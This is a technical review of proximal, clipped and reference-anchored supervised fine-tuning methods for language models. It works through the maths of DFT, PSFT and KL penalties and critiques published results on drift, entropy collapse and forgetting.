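# Proximal, clipped and reference-anchored supervised fine-tuning of language models

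## Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient, and the tools borrowed from reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model that has already been pretrained on a very large body of text. Developers collect prompts paired with example answers and adjust the model to give those answers a higher probability. This is the usual way to make a pretrained model follow instructions or write out the steps of a mathematics problem. SFT is popular because it needs only the examples, with no scoring system or trial and error, and so takes few resources. A well-known drawback is that training on one kind of task often damages abilities the model had before. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, suspect that the damage comes from overly large updates, which are more likely when the examples differ from the pretraining text.

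The other main kind of further training is reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that scored well. RL researchers worked out years ago how to keep one round of training from changing a model too much, and since 2025 several groups have applied their methods to SFT. The transfer has a mathematical basis, because the gradient of the SFT loss can be written in the same form as the gradient used in RL.

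### The loss for one token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in RL terms: the text so far is a state, the next token is an action, and the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Training is on-policy when the current model generated the answers it trains on, and off-policy when they came from elsewhere, as in ordinary SFT.

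Take a single position in an example answer. The token that the example contains there is the target token, and p is the probability the model now gives it. The SFT loss at that position is

loss = −log p

with the natural logarithm. At p = 0.01 the loss is about 4.6, at p = 0.5 it is 0.69, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.01. The loss for a whole answer is the sum over its tokens, each conditioned on the example's own earlier tokens.

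Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss, written ∇. By the chain rule,

∇(−log p) = −(1/p) ∇p

So SFT moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises p, scaled by 1/p. Much of the recent literature is a debate about this 1/p factor.

### The same gradient as a policy gradient

In RL the quantity to maximise is the expected reward, the average score of what the model produces. Its gradient, the policy gradient, is an average over actions v that the model itself draws:

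average over v drawn from the model of [ R(v) ∇log π(v) ]

where π(v) is the probability of v under the model and R(v) is its reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, bring the SFT gradient into this shape. They work with whole answers, but the steps are the same for one token.

1. Start from the SFT gradient, −∇log π(target).
2. Rewrite it as a sum over every token v in the vocabulary, using an indicator that equals 1 when v is the target and 0 otherwise: −Σ 1[v = target] ∇log π(v). All terms but one are zero, so nothing has changed.
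3. Multiply and divide each term by π(v): −Σ π(v) · (1[v = target] / π(v)) · ∇log π(v).
4. A sum weighted by π(v) is an average over tokens drawn from the model. The gradient is therefore minus the average of (1[v = target] / π(v)) ∇log π(v).

Comparing the last line with the policy gradient shows that gradient descent on the SFT loss is the same as policy gradient ascent with a reward of 1/p for the target token and zero for every other token. This implicit reward grows as the current model's probability for the target, p, falls. It is 100 at p = 0.01 and barely more than 1 at p = 0.99.

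Wu and colleagues regard this reward as badly posed because it is largest for the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. They attribute the poorer generalisation of SFT largely to this reward. *GFT* (2026) repeats the derivation and describes SFT as a degenerate case of RL, with a very sparse reward and high variance.

The algebra is correct, but the high variance it implies would arise only if tokens were sampled from the model, which SFT does not do. With p = 0.01, 99 draws in 100 would on average contribute nothing, and the remaining one would be weighted by 100. SFT takes the target from the example instead, and its loss gives the average exactly. The reward also changes with the model. The model produces the target with probability p and the reward for doing so is 1/p, so the expected reward is always 1, however good or bad the model becomes. In this interpretation,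 SFT uses a reward that is recomputed at each step and treated as a constant while the gradient is taken, rather than maximizing a fixed score. Wu and colleagues present the RL interpretation as a theoretical lens.

SFT can also be read as a policy gradient without the 1/p factor. Zhu and colleagues keep the average over the dataset and give every target token an advantage of 1, where an action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average action in that state. The two accounts describe the same update and differ only in whether they average over the dataset's tokens or the model's own. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) considers a model trained by SFT on those of its own answers that pass a validity check. It proves that the update equals that of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a reward of 1 for valid answers and 0 for the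 rest, up to a scaling by the share of valid answers. Importance weights, which correct for samples drawn from a different distribution, enter only when some of the answers come from another source, so the 1/p factor appears because the data is off-policy.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

If the factor 1/p is the trouble, the obvious remedy is to multiply by p. Wu and colleagues do this in Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), whose loss at one position is

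DFT loss = −sg(p) log p

Here sg stands for stop-gradient, an instruction to the software to treat what is inside the brackets as a constant when it differentiates. Without it, the product rule would add a second term. With it, the gradient is

−sg(p) · (1/p) · ∇p = −∇p

since sg(p) and p are the same number. DFT therefore has exactly the gradient one would get by maximising the probability p itself in place of its logarithm. It is also the policy gradient, for that one position, with a reward of 1 for the target and 0 for anything else.

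The effect on training is easier to see in the logits, the raw scores the model computes for each token. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating them and normalising the results to sum to 1. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) derives how strongly various losses push on the target token's logit. The push is 1 − p for SFT and p(1 − p) for DFT.

| p | Implicit reward 1/p | SFT push, 1 − p | DFT push, p(1 − p) |
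|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

The SFT push never exceeds 1. At p = 0.01, ∇p is multiplied by 100, but ∇p is itself tiny there because the softmax is nearly flat at low probabilities, so the two effects cancel. SFT therefore pushes a token at p = 0.01 only about twice as hard as one at p = 0.5. As the last column shows, DFT pushes a token at p = 0.01 no harder than one at p = 0.99, so it treats tokens the model gives almost no probability much like those it has already learned. Its push is greatest at p = 0.5. DFT thus removes most of the push that SFT applies to improbable tokens.

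Li and colleagues place both losses in one family, (1 − p^α)/α, for which the push is p^α(1 − p). The family becomes the ordinary log-loss as α shrinks to zero, and it has the gradient of DFT at α = 1. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, and measured its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The log-loss gave 17.0 per cent and the α = 1 loss gave 32.8. When they kept the log-loss, with its 1/p factor intact, but skipped every token whose probability was below 0.2, accuracy was 32.0 per cent. On this task, at least, almost all of DFT's gain seems to come from leaving improbable tokens alone, and the reward on the remaining tokens seems to matter little.

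A second result also weakens the RL explanation. The derivation for whole answers weights each example by the probability of its whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. For a hundred tokens at 0.9 each, that product is about 0.00003, which leaves almost no training signal. When Wu and colleagues tried this weighting on the same small model, average accuracy was 15.8 per cent, against 15.9 before any training. Weighting token by token, as DFT does, gave 31.6. But the token-by-token loss maximises a sum of token probabilities, each conditioned on the example's earlier tokens, rather than the probability of producing the whole example answer. DFT is therefore an approximation, and the best argument for it is its empirical results. It can also drift and become unstable, and it can fall behind SFT on unfamiliar facts.

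Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, observe that SFT on selected good answers maximises a lower bound on the RL objective. Their importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) adds weights that tighten this bound. Computing the weights requires a separate reference model, as Wu and colleagues point out, whereas DFT needs only the probabilities of the model being trained.

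### Probability ratios, TRPO and PPO

DFT changes how much each token contributes to an update, but it doesn't limit how far the updates can move the model in total. To set that limit, researchers turned to an older part of RL.

The policy gradient is an average over actions drawn from the current policy, so after a single update the samples are, strictly speaking, out of date. Discarding them is wasteful, since collecting them is often the most resource-intensive part of training. But taking many steps on one batch can move the policy further than the data justify. Suppose an action had probability 0.2 and turned out better than average. Each step raises its probability because of the same observation, which was only evidence that the action beat the average of the policy that collected it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated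 steps of this sort often produce destructively large updates.

Part of the repair is to keep count of how far each action has moved. Let the old policy be the one that collected the samples. The probability ratio is

r = (probability of the action now) / (probability under the old policy)

The ratio r equals 1 at the start, and 1.5 once an action's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3. Multiplying each advantage A by r corrects for having drawn the samples from the old policy, and the average of r·A is the surrogate objective. This objective doesn't limit how far the new policy can move from the old one. If an action has positive advantage, the surrogate keeps increasing until the action's probability reaches 1, which means a ratio of 1,000 for an action that started at 0.001.

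Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an earlier method, maximises the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence between the old policy and the new one below a small number δ. KL divergence, defined below, measures how far one distribution is from another. The constraint defines a trust region, a neighbourhood of the old policy within which the surrogate is reliable. TRPO approximates the constraint by a quadratic and applies the conjugate gradient algorithm, which most training code does not implement. The theory behind TRPO recommends a penalty, subtracting β times the KL divergence from the objective. Schulman and colleagues explain that TRPO uses a constraint instead because no single β suits different problems, or even every stage of training on one problem.

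Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), their own method, replaces the constraint with clipping. For each sampled action it maximises

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where clip holds r within the stated range and ε is a small number such as 0.2. When the advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once r passes 1.2, so the gradient from that action vanishes. When the advantage is negative, the same happens once r falls below 0.8. The minimum matters in the remaining cases. If a good action has somehow *lost* probability and its ratio is 0.7, the unclipped term is the smaller one, its gradient survives, and training can still repair the mistake. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) sums up the appeal: clipping approximates a trust region without the cost of second-order methods such as TRPO.

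Two properties of the clip matter a great deal for language models. First, the limit is relative to the token's starting probability. With ε = 0.2, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before its gradient vanishes, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Second, the limit is soft. Clipping removes the gradient of an action whose ratio is out of range but does not pull the ratio back, and updates for other actions can push it further out because all actions share the same parameters.

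Schulman and colleagues compared the alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random, largely because of a very low score on one task. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82. The best KL penalty with a fixed β scored 0.72, and the best with a β adjusted during training scored 0.74. The results show very clearly that some limit is needed, but they are much weaker evidence that clipping beats a KL penalty, since the margin is only 0.08. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, so it would be rash to assume that the ranking holds for language models.

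### KL divergence in two directions, and entropy

For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens, the KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log( P(i) / Q(i) )

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is an average over P, so swapping P and Q generally changes its value, which matters in practice for fine-tuning.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. A frozen reference model gives each of them 0.5, and after training the model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Then

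KL(reference‖trained) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

KL(trained‖reference) = 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

The first figure is large because the reference model often uses the second token and the trained model has nearly dropped it. If training reduced that token's probability to zero, the first divergence would become infinite, while the second would rise only to 0.69. If instead the reference model had probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the trained model used both tokens equally, KL(reference‖trained) would be 0.64 and KL(trained‖reference) would be 1.61. A penalty on KL(reference‖trained) is therefore largest when the trained model drops tokens the reference model often uses, and a penalty on KL(trained‖reference) is largest when it starts using tokens the reference model rarely uses. Authors often call the first direction forward KL and the second reverse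 KL. TRPO constrains KL(old‖new).

The ordinary SFT loss is a divergence of this kind, because KL(P‖model) reduces to −log p when P puts all its probability on the target token.

KL divergence also reflects changes in the distribution that the ratio on a single token misses. Suppose the probabilities of three tokens change from 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. If the first token is the target, its ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect, even though the KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.9.

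Entropy describes a single distribution and involves no comparison:

H(P) = −Σ P(i) log P(i)

Entropy is high when probability is spread over many tokens and zero when one token has all of it. An even split between two tokens has entropy 0.69, and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 has entropy 0.06. RL practitioners monitor entropy because a policy with very low entropy produces nearly the same answer each time, so it explores little. Schulman and colleagues mention an optional entropy bonus for PPO. SFT has no such term, and its loss at any one position reaches zero only when the target token's probability p is 1, which also makes the entropy zero.

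The fine-tuning methods that borrow these tools fall into two main families, based on which model they measure movement from. One family limits movement from an old policy, here a recent copy of the model in training, refreshed every few steps. Its main example is Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning (PSFT), in which Zhu and colleagues apply PPO's clip to the target tokens. The other family anchors the model to a frozen reference model, usually the one that training started from. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) does this by adding a KL penalty to the DFT loss.

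## What goes wrong: drift, entropy collapse and the instability of probability-rescaled losses

Papers on constrained fine-tuning report three problems with the training they aim to improve: the model moves too far from where it started, its next-token distribution narrows to a few tokens, and it loses abilities it had before. Each problem can occur without the others, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the others, but many papers treat them as a single problem. For example, *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that excessive drift is the main cause of forgetting.

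### Measuring drift, entropy collapse and forgetting

Drift is the movement of a model's output distribution away from that of the reference model. Researchers usually measure it as a KL divergence averaged over a set of prompts, and the result depends on both the direction of the KL and the choice of prompts. KL on prompts from the new task includes the change that training was meant to produce, while KL on other prompts measures side effects.

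Entropy collapse occurs when the next-token distribution concentrates on very few tokens. It is measured by the average entropy over token positions. Low entropy is appropriate when only one token is correct, as with the last digit of a sum, but it is a problem when several continuations are acceptable and the model puts nearly all the probability on one.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) measures forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on tasks outside the training data, and gain as the rise in accuracy on the target task. The non-target tasks include two safety datasets, because fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour. Benchmark accuracy can also fall for superficial reasons, such as a changed answer format, so *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) also compares the model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training.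 On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, a model trained by RL scored 0.94 and one trained by SFT scored 0.56.

The measures don't always change together, as a case with two possible next words shows. Suppose the base model gives the words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and training changes them to 0.99 and 0.01. Entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.06 and KL(base‖trained) is about 1.2, but a test that takes the model's most likely word gives the same result as before. If training instead changes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, KL(base‖trained) is about 1.8 and the model's answer changes, but entropy stays the same.

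### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

The best evidence that it does comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings, using either SFT or GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group. The GRPO runs used only a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. As accuracy on the new task rose, the RL models' scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely fell, while the SFT models' scores fell considerably.

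To find out what predicts forgetting, they ran a toy experiment in which a small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label pictures of digits. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different output distributions were perfectly accurate on the digits. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The SFT and RL runs fell on one curve when forgetting was plotted against KL(base‖trained) on the digit images. A quadratic fit explained 96 per cent of the variance in forgetting, compared with 71 per cent for the language models. In the toy experiment, measures of weight change explained only 34 to 58 per cent. KL in the opposite direction explained 93 per cent, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one direction over the other.

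This correlation doesn't show that drift causes forgetting, but Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the link more directly. For each digit image, they calculated the perfectly accurate label distribution closest in KL to the base model, then ran SFT on labels drawn from it. This SFT forgot less than RL did. In this toy setting, at least, the target distribution matters more for forgetting than the training algorithm does.

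They attribute RL's small KL to training on the model's own answers, to which the base model already assigns fairly high probability. On the science questions, a simplified RL method that used only the model's correct answers preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which trains on a fixed set of right and wrong answers, caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy data protects the model but doubt that KL explains why. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, SFT on a larger model's answers raised the MMLU score by 11.1 points but lost 38.5 points on other tasks, while GRPO gained 14.6 points on MMLU with no loss elsewhere. Removing GRPO's KL penalty left the trade-off about the same, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. The link between KL and forgetting also did not always hold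 in their experiments. Wang and colleagues overstate the agreement when they cite both papers as identifying drift as the cause.

The result on GRPO's penalty gives little evidence about adding one to SFT, because on-policy training already stays close to the base model and leaves a penalty little to correct. Chen and colleagues' results with Self-SFT, which trains on the initial model's own correct answers, are harder to reconcile with the KL account. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to that model, as measured by KL(new‖base). Self-SFT therefore has much the same target as the labels that worked so well in the toy experiment, yet it caused severe forgetting. This may be because SFT on a finite sample memorises particular answers and ends up far from the distribution they came from.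 Consistent with that, a learning rate ten times lower reduced the forgetting, though the model then never reached the same target accuracy. Generating fresh answers at the start of each epoch matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task with little or no forgetting.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on science questions with SFT and with RL. They then identified the attention heads (the units that carry information between token positions) that the base and fine-tuned models used to answer chemistry questions. The base model relied on 297 heads. The RL model still used about 68 per cent of them and the SFT model about 52 per cent. The RL model also kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its output distribution was further from the base model's in KL divergence.

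That is a counterexample to any simple rule that more KL means more forgetting, but it doesn't cleanly test the relation in *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task, whereas Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the retention benchmarks. They also started their RL run from the SFT model, so they compared SFT with SFT followed by RL. They tested one model and give no KL values. KL on the new task's prompts seems useful as a warning sign, but not as a replacement for testing the earlier abilities directly.

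### Why Dynamic Fine-Tuning drifts

DFT multiplies each token's log-loss by the token's own probability, so improbable tokens contribute little to the update. Despite this apparent caution, *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports severe drift in a model trained with DFT on medical questions. The drift probably occurs because DFT lacks the correction that SFT applies when a target token loses probability.

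Suppose updates for other tokens, which share the same parameters, lower a target token's probability p from 0.3 to 0.03. Under SFT, the gradient that raises the token's logit has size 1 − p, which grows from 0.7 to 0.97, and later steps tend to restore the probability. Under DFT, the gradient has size p(1 − p), which shrinks from 0.21 to 0.03, so later steps do less to restore it. Below p = 0.5, the DFT gradient shrinks as a token becomes less likely and grows as it becomes more likely. Tokens that are already fairly likely therefore dominate the update and gain probability at the expense of other tokens.

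The effect is starkest where the examples disagree. Suppose that after the same text, 60 per cent of the examples continue with one word and 40 per cent with another. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives the words 0.6 and 0.4. DFT has the gradient of

0.6 · p(first word) + 0.4 · p(second word)

which is highest when the first word has probability 1. The second word heads towards zero even though it appears in two-fifths of the data. Entropy falls towards zero as well, and if the base model used both words, KL(base‖trained) grows without limit. In this case one mechanism produces both drift and entropy collapse.

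Wu and colleagues see a related pattern in trained models. SFT raised the probabilities of training tokens across the board, while DFT raised some and lowered others, which they interpret as better regularisation. They contrast DFT with the older focal loss, which multiplies −log p by (1 − p)^γ, with γ a positive constant, to concentrate training on the cases a model gets wrong. DFT deliberately does the reverse, because they think large models now suffer more from memorising than from failing to fit. That may be true, but DFT gives low-probability tokens little weight whether they are not worth memorising or are facts the model has yet to learn.

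### The lower-bound argument, premise by premise

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* explains the drift differently, with a five-step argument based on a lower bound on expected reward. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the example answer exactly and 0 otherwise. Throughout this argument, p is the model's probability for a whole example answer. If every prompt counts equally, the expected reward J is the average of p over the examples.

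1. The examples come from a reference distribution, here the source of the data, and not from the model. One can still write J as an average over that distribution by weighting each reward by u, the model's probability divided by the reference distribution's.
2. For every positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Putting 1 + log u in place of u gives a quantity that never exceeds J. Apart from constants, it is the log-likelihood that SFT maximises.
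3. The same inequality works with an auxiliary distribution q. Each example then gets the weight q divided by the reference probability, and u becomes the model's probability divided by q. Choosing q proportional to the reference probability times p, and freezing it during each step, gives the whole-answer DFT loss.
4. The DFT bound is strictly tighter than the SFT bound whenever p differs between examples.
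5. As training goes on, p becomes more uneven and q concentrates on fewer examples. The bound loosens, the weights vary more, and training becomes unstable.

Steps 1 to 3 are sound if the reference distribution covers the rewarded answers. The proof of step 4 compares the plain average of log p with an average weighted by p, which is larger because p and log p rise together. But both expressions omit the constants dropped in steps 2 and 3, which don't affect the gradient but do affect the bound's value. Without the constants, neither expression can be positive, and J can't be negative, so both lie below J trivially.

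The conclusion of step 4 still holds in the simplest case when the constants are restored. If the examples are weighted equally and the reference distribution produces only the example answers, then u in step 3 equals J for every example. The full bounds are 1 + log J for DFT and 1 plus the average of log p for SFT. The DFT bound is at least as tight because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average.

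Step 5 fails in the same case, because the gap between J and 1 + log J depends only on J and shrinks as J rises. Suppose training improves one of two examples and neglects the other.

| p for the two examples | J | Full SFT bound | Full DFT bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 and 0.05 | 0.52 | −0.50 | 0.35 |

The probabilities have become more uneven, but DFT's gap below J has narrowed from 0.19 to 0.17. Only the concentration of weight described in step 5 still holds. The neglected example's share of the weight falls from 10 per cent to about 5, so it has even less influence on the next update.

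DFT doesn't need the bound. The gradient of the whole-answer DFT loss is minus the gradient of p, and J is the average of p, so each step already follows the gradient of expected reward. A gap between J and a bound on it can't explain why a method that maximizes J directly goes wrong. The problem must be J itself or how slowly gradient steps can increase it. J rewards verbatim reproduction of the examples, it can rise while the probability of some examples falls toward zero, and it provides almost no gradient for an answer to which the model assigns very low probability. An RL algorithm with the same exact-match reward would have the same problems.

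Weighting each token separately is not mathematically equivalent to this whole-answer theory, although *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes its token-level implementation that way. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.01, whole-answer weighting multiplies both log-losses by 0.009, the product of the two probabilities, while DFT multiplies the first by 0.9 and the second by 0.01.

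The paper's empirical check also has a problem. It uses final accuracy as a proxy for the tightness of a bound, and reports that accuracy on medical tests rises from SFT to the paper's anchored method to DAPO, an RL algorithm. By that proxy, DFT should beat SFT, but in the same comparison DFT scores 26.0 per cent and SFT scores 33.4 per cent.

### Why the loss works on mathematics and fails on medical facts

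The medical experiment trained LLaMA-2-7B, a general-purpose model, for three epochs on 10,000 multiple-choice medical questions from MedMCQA. The published curves track KL from the base model and accuracy on MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU. Under DFT, KL rises to a high level and accuracy falls from 30.5 to 26.7 per cent on medical MMLU and from 33.8 to 31.2 per cent on MedMCQA. Random guessing on four-option questions would score 25 per cent, so the base model had little medical knowledge to lose. The curves alone can't show whether the drift caused the fall in accuracy.

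A rough calculation shows how poorly DFT suits unfamiliar material. It assumes that training changes only the target token's logit, in very small steps. The table gives the training time, in arbitrary units, for that token to reach a probability of 0.5.

| Starting probability | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 1,013 |

A token that starts at probability 0.001 takes less than six times as long to train as one that starts at 0.3 under SFT, but about 280 times as long under DFT. Real training changes many logits at once, so these ratios show the general pattern rather than exact training times.

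This may do little harm in mathematics. A model pretrained on a lot of mathematics already assigns high probability to most steps of a worked solution, and many of the improbable tokens may reflect one writer's choice of wording. In a medical answer, the improbable token is often the name of a drug or disease, which is what the example is meant to teach. The results of Wu and colleagues fit this account. DFT beat SFT by an average of 13.6 points on five mathematics benchmarks with the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but by only 1.4 points with LLaMA-3.2-3B, which averaged 1.2 per cent before training.

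The amount of data also matters. With 100,000 medical examples instead of 10,000, DFT overtook SFT, averaging 38.1 per cent on the three medical tests against SFT's 35.7. A slow start would produce this pattern, because improbable tokens eventually become likely enough to get substantial updates. The result is harder to reconcile with drift that steadily worsens during training.

Missing knowledge can't fully explain the result, though. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 65.3 per cent on the same medical tests before any fine-tuning. Training on 10,000 examples lowered that to 45.7 with DFT and 60.0 with SFT. A model that can choose the right option may still assign low probability to the text of the training answers. One sample answer is a passage of textbook notes in which "important" appears as "impoant". But a slow start would only leave the model's score where it was, so a loss of about 20 points suggests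 that DFT damaged abilities the model already had, as crowding out could. The ranking was reversed for Qwen2.5-72B, whose average fell from 72.9 to 33.8 per cent with SFT but only to 71.6 with DFT.

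## Clipping token probabilities against the previous policy

DFT rescales each token's gradient without limiting how far the token's probability can move. Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning (PSFT), which Zhu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, instead keeps the ordinary SFT update almost unchanged. It removes a target token's gradient once the token's probability has risen by a set proportion since the last copy of the model.

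### The objective and its one working limit

PSFT takes its objective from PPO, with two changes. The tokens come from a fixed dataset rather than from the old policy, and because every target token counts as correct, Zhu and colleagues set the advantage to 1. For each target token, training then maximises

min( r, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) )

where r is the token's probability ratio against the old policy. They recommend 0.2 or 0.28 for ε.

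Only the upper of the formula's two limits has any effect. With ε = 0.28, the permitted range is 0.72 to 1.28, and the cases are as follows.

| r | Clipped r | Smaller of the two | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.5 | survives |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | survives |
| 1.5 | 1.28 | 1.28 | zero |

When r is below the lower limit, clipping raises it, but the minimum is still the unclipped value, so clipping does not remove the gradient. The objective therefore simplifies to min(r, 1 + ε). In PPO, the lower limit applies to actions with a negative advantage, whose probability training tries to reduce, but SFT has no such actions.

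PSFT limits how fast a target token can gain probability. It doesn't limit how much probability a target token can lose through updates for other tokens, and it doesn't directly limit the probabilities of non-target tokens.

### The gradient compared with those of SFT and DFT

For one target token with current probability p, the gradient of the PSFT objective is

r · 1[r ≤ 1 + ε] · ∇log p

where the indicator 1[…] equals 1 while the ratio is within the limit and 0 once it has gone past. Since r = p/p_old and ∇log p = ∇p/p, the p cancels and the gradient below the limit is ∇p/p_old. The three methods then differ only in what multiplies ∇p.

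| Method | Multiplier of ∇p |
|---|---|
| SFT | 1/p |
| DFT | 1 |
| PSFT | 1/p_old, then 0 once p exceeds (1 + ε) · p_old |

Right after a copy, p equals p_old, so the PSFT gradient equals the SFT gradient, including the large factor for improbable tokens that Wu and colleagues designed DFT to remove.

Between copies, and short of the limit, PSFT pushes a token's probability up r times as strongly as SFT would at that point. A token whose probability has risen by 20 per cent since the last copy gets 1.2 times the push, and one that has lost half its probability gets half. PSFT is therefore slower than SFT to repair falling tokens. DFT has the same weakness, but in PSFT it lasts only until the next copy, which sets r back to 1.

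### The training loop

Training repeats three steps.

1. Copy the current model. The copy is the old policy, and it supplies p_old for every target token in the next batch of examples.
2. Split the batch into mini-batches and take one gradient step on each, comparing each target token's present probability with its p_old.
3. Discard the copy, make a new one, and draw the next batch.

In their mathematics experiments, Zhu and colleagues used batches of 256 examples and mini-batches of 32, which gives eight gradient steps before the old policy is refreshed. The first is always a pure SFT step because the current and old policies are still identical. PSFT differs from SFT only to the extent that the old policy is out of date, and Zhu and colleagues note that refreshing it at every step would turn PSFT back into plain SFT. The same thing happens in RL, where *It's Not You, It's Clipping* (2025)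 describes an unclipped GRPO baseline that takes a single update per batch, which holds the ratio at exactly 1.

The published settings mention no second pass over a batch. If there is none, each example is used in only one of the eight steps. When training reaches the last mini-batch, the ratios of its tokens have moved away from 1 only because of the seven earlier steps, which trained on other examples. The clip would then skip tokens whose probability had already risen 28 per cent because of what those examples have in common with the current one. It would not limit how much the model learns from a single example within a batch.

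### How far the limit lets a token move

The figures in this section are calculated from the formula, with ε = 0.28 unless the table lists a different value. Zhu and colleagues do not report them.

A probability can't exceed 1, so a token's ratio can't exceed 1/p_old. If the old probability is above 1/1.28, or about 0.78, the ratio can't reach the limit of 1.28, and the clip never removes the token's gradient. PSFT can therefore let entropy fall sharply between one copy of the old policy and the next. With two possible tokens, for example, raising the probability of one from 0.78 to 0.99 lowers the entropy from 0.53 to 0.06 nats, and the clip doesn't prevent it.

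Clipping tightly limits how much an improbable token's probability can rise in one interval between copies, but the limit is very loose over many intervals. A token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 before it loses its gradient. The next interval starts from 0.0128, so the token can then rise to about 0.0164. After n intervals the limit is 0.01 × 1.28ⁿ, which is 0.41 after fifteen intervals and 0.52 after sixteen. The table gives the number of intervals a token needs to pass 0.5 if it ends every interval exactly at the limit.

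| Starting probability | Intervals at ε = 0.28 | Intervals at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 26 | 35 |
| 0.0001 | 35 | 47 |

One pass through the mathematics dataset took 178 batches, so sixteen intervals are less than a tenth of an epoch. The PSFT version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that Zhu and colleagues chose for their detailed tests had trained for 1,300 steps. As in PPO, the clip softly limits how fast the policy changes, but it does not bound the total drift over a run of that length.

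Zhu and colleagues also present a proof that PSFT converges at the same rate as ordinary SFT, with the average squared gradient shrinking roughly as 1/√T over T steps. The result does not establish how far the trained model ends up from the starting model. The proof also has gaps, because it treats the objective as one fixed, smooth function. In practice, the objective changes every time the previous policy is refreshed, and the gradient drops abruptly from its full size to zero at the clipping limit.

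### Which tokens lose their gradient

Zhu and colleagues attribute the clip's benefit to its effect on training data that deviate significantly from the model's distribution. They write that "these tokens will have no gradient", and that this avoids large updates and preserves generalisation.

The formula doesn't support the claim as it stands, because clipping depends on how much a token's probability has recently risen, whatever its starting value. A target token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 starts every interval with a ratio of 1 and receives the full SFT gradient. It loses that gradient only when its probability passes 1.28 in 100,000, after training has begun to succeed on it.

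A weaker version of the claim holds. If training changes only the target token's logit, that logit must rise by 0.25 to reach the limit when the token's probability starts at 0.01, by 0.58 when it starts at 0.5, and by 1.31 when it starts at 0.7. SFT also produces larger gradients on the logits of improbable tokens. Clipping therefore affects mostly improbable tokens, but only after their first gains.

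*Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) does reduce the gradient of tokens solely because they are unlikely under the current model. Its trust-region SFT keeps the usual multiplier 1/p when a token's probability p is at least a threshold α, and uses the constant 1/α below it. With α = 0.1, for example, the multiplier for a token with probability 0.01 is 10 instead of SFT's 100. The rule needs no old policy, and it reduces the gradient without setting it to zero.

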